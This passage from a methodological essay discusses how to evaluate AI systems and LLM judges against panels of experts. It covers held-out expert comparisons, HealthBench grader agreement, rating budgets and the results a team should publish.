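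Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" or "tie" option and saying exactly when to use it. If a team can't do that, they recommend asking raters for every reasonable answer. A team that already has single choices can have people rate about 100 items both ways, once with a single choice and once with every reasonable answer, to estimate $F$. In the simulations, this worked almost as well as having the full sets. For teams that can't collect any more ratings, they found that KL divergence often did best among the remaining measures, provided it compares the judge with the human shares and not the other way round.

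### Comparing the system with a held-out expert

People who dispute a system's low score often argue that human experts would score no better. A team can check this by removing one expert from the panel and scoring both that expert and the system against the remaining experts.

A system and a person must be measured against the same target for the comparison to be fair. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues compared LLM judges' scores with people's scores for how well answers met a task's requirements. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.418 with those of single people, lower than the 0.474 between two people. Their correlation with the average of three people was higher, at 0.519, but an average is less erratic than one person's scores and therefore easier to match.

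*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a check on an automated grader. Three senior physicians marked replies to 159 questions. The researchers scored each physician against the shared judgement of the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two differed. They accepted the grader if its score reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' mean. The second condition is easier to meet with a small test, since fewer questions make the interval wider. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie above a limit set in advance.

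*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two groups of physicians independently make the same 82,500 decisions. Eighty of the 90 doctors in one group were residents, while all 45 in the other were more senior. The level of agreement between the groups is a useful reference for an automated grader, but it reflects differences in seniority as well as ordinary disagreement.

Even with a fair target, a system gains an advantage by siding with the majority. When one expert from the panel of five is scored against the other four, with half a mark for a tie, that expert averages 65%. A system that always gives the panel's majority answer averages 85% when scored the same way. The team should therefore also compare the system with a small panel's majority vote. A system that beats every individual but only equals the panel has learned to predict the consensus. That may be useful,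 but a claim of superhuman skill needs evidence from outside the panel, such as biopsies.

### What HealthBench's grader score means

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether a reply meets each criterion. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians' decisions on macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which evaluates Google's AI summaries of medical information, closely reproduced this result, with a score of 0.707 for the same grader on 3,000 of the cases.

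Borgohain and Mariathas think the figure mainly reflects how often the two physicians on a case disagreed, which caps any grader's score. A rough calculation from how often the physicians disagreed and how often they marked a criterion as met puts the cap above 0.709.

| Who is graded against the physicians | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| A second physician | about 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.709 |
| A grader that is right whenever the two physicians agree | about 0.80 to 0.86 |

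The last row is a range because the score depends on how the grader handles the split cases. A grader that made no mistakes on the agreed cases would score at least 0.80. GPT-4.1 scored lower, so although it matches a physician about as well as another physician would, part of its shortfall comes from mistakes on agreed cases.

Whether that is good enough depends on how consistently the grader's mistakes favour certain kinds of reply. The 186 physicians' biases partly cancel out, but a single grader's biases affect the scores of every system it marks. If it scores long replies too highly, for instance, every developer who tests on HealthBench has a reason to make its system's replies longer.

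The 0.709 also covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* graded 3,474 of Google's summaries, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were each written for a single conversation. It had no comparable check on how well GPT-4.1 handles those criteria.

### When LLM judges agree with one another

Some teams try to do without experts by asking several LLM judges and trusting the result when they agree. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether such agreement means anything. Five judges, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and three people per item scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The figures are average correlations between pairs:

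| What they scored | Two people | Two LLM judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer contained hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Whether the answer met the task's requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level between people. For task requirements, which a rater can check, it was 88% of that level. In a separate set of 2,430 comparisons between answers to health questions, the average kappa was 0.445 between two judges and 0.128 between a judge and a person.

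Combining more judges moved the result closer to what the judges had in common, but not closer to what people thought. Further training on human ratings led models to use more of the rating scale, but hardly changed which answers they rated higher.

The study oddly treats hallucination as subjective, although an answer's claims are either true or false. People may have disagreed because they didn't know the facts. The contrast between subjective and checkable questions therefore depends on a single checkable rubric, and people didn't agree closely on any of the three rubrics. The gap in the table is still large enough that agreement among LLM judges shouldn't replace asking people. A team assessing any panel of judges needs the figures in all three columns.

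### From test scores to a hospital

AI tools that score well against expert labels may still disappoint in practice. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf describe cases of this in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), a hospital field study. They warn in the subtitle against training and evaluating tools on experts' "know-what", as opposed to what experts know how to do.

A label may record a radiologist's conclusion that a shadow is harmless, but not how she reached it. On a difficult scan, she might look up last year's scan, call the doctor who ordered the new one, or ask for another image. A tool trained only on the labels can match her answers on stored images and still be of little help with a patient whose case is difficult because the image isn't enough.

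One hospital's experience can't show how often this happens, and the tools of 2021 were far weaker than current ones. But the problem is with the test, and a stronger model can still get a top score on it. A hospital can run the system alongside its staff for some months without letting it affect patients, and record where staff decided differently and what information they used that the system didn't have. It can then check what happened to the patients.

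### How many experts and items a test needs

A test is repeatable if other experts and other items from the same populations would lead to the same conclusion. Someone who guesses on ten yes-or-no items has a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. With 100 items, the chance of getting at least 80 right is practically zero.

A team with a fixed number of judgements can rate more items or collect more ratings per item. Two papers seem to give opposite advice on which to choose. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating on each of $n$ documents than with two ratings on each of $n/2$ documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations based on seven datasets that as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison more repeatable.

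Much of the conflict probably comes from what each test measures. If a team only wants an average score, and each of $N$ items gets $K$ ratings from different people, the variance of that average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NK}$$

A fixed budget sets the total number of ratings, $NK$, so the second part can't change, and the first is smallest when every rating goes to a new item. If both variances are 0.1 on a pass-or-fail scale, 1,000 single ratings give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and ten ratings on each of 100 items give 3.3. But we can't learn how experts divide on an item from a single rating, so any test that compares a system with the distribution of judgements needs many ratings on at least some items.

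The formula also assumes that each rating comes from a different person, which very few expert panels can manage. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies differed so much in their average marks for boundaries that another three could easily have averaged half a point higher or lower. This uncertainty would remain however many replies the first three rated. It matters less when the same psychiatrists mark two competing systems, because a strict marker is strict with both.

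*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) confirms that a test needs more ratings per item when raters' individual habits are taken into account. When the simulation tracked each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Few hospitals can recruit 100 psychiatrists. A realistic compromise is to collect two ratings on each of 1,000 replies to compare systems, and 20 ratings on each of another 100 to learn how experts disagree. That makes 4,000 judgements, or about 130 hours of work at two minutes each, and the team should rotate the work among as many people as it can find.

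### What to publish

Someone outside the team should be able to recalculate every result and apply a different rule to the disputed items. For that, the team needs to publish:

- who the experts were, how the team found them, and the exact question and instructions they received, including whether they could accept more than one answer
- each expert's judgement of each item under a code name, with any reasons they gave (on a small panel colleagues may guess who is who, so the experts have to consent)
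- how often experts repeated their own answers when they saw an item again
- the number of items at each level of agreement, and how many of those had each answer
- the scores of the system and of held-out experts at each level, against the same target and with confidence intervals
- for a system that predicts the experts' division, its cross-entropy and the lowest value anyone could have reached
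- for an LLM judge, its agreement with people, people's agreement with one another, and the judges' agreement among themselves, on the kind of item it will mark
- where the items have correct answers, the highest average accuracy that the experts' disagreements allow, and any later outcomes that show who was right
- the rule the system follows on contested items, who chose it, and how often the system kept to it
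- what happened when people used the system in their work
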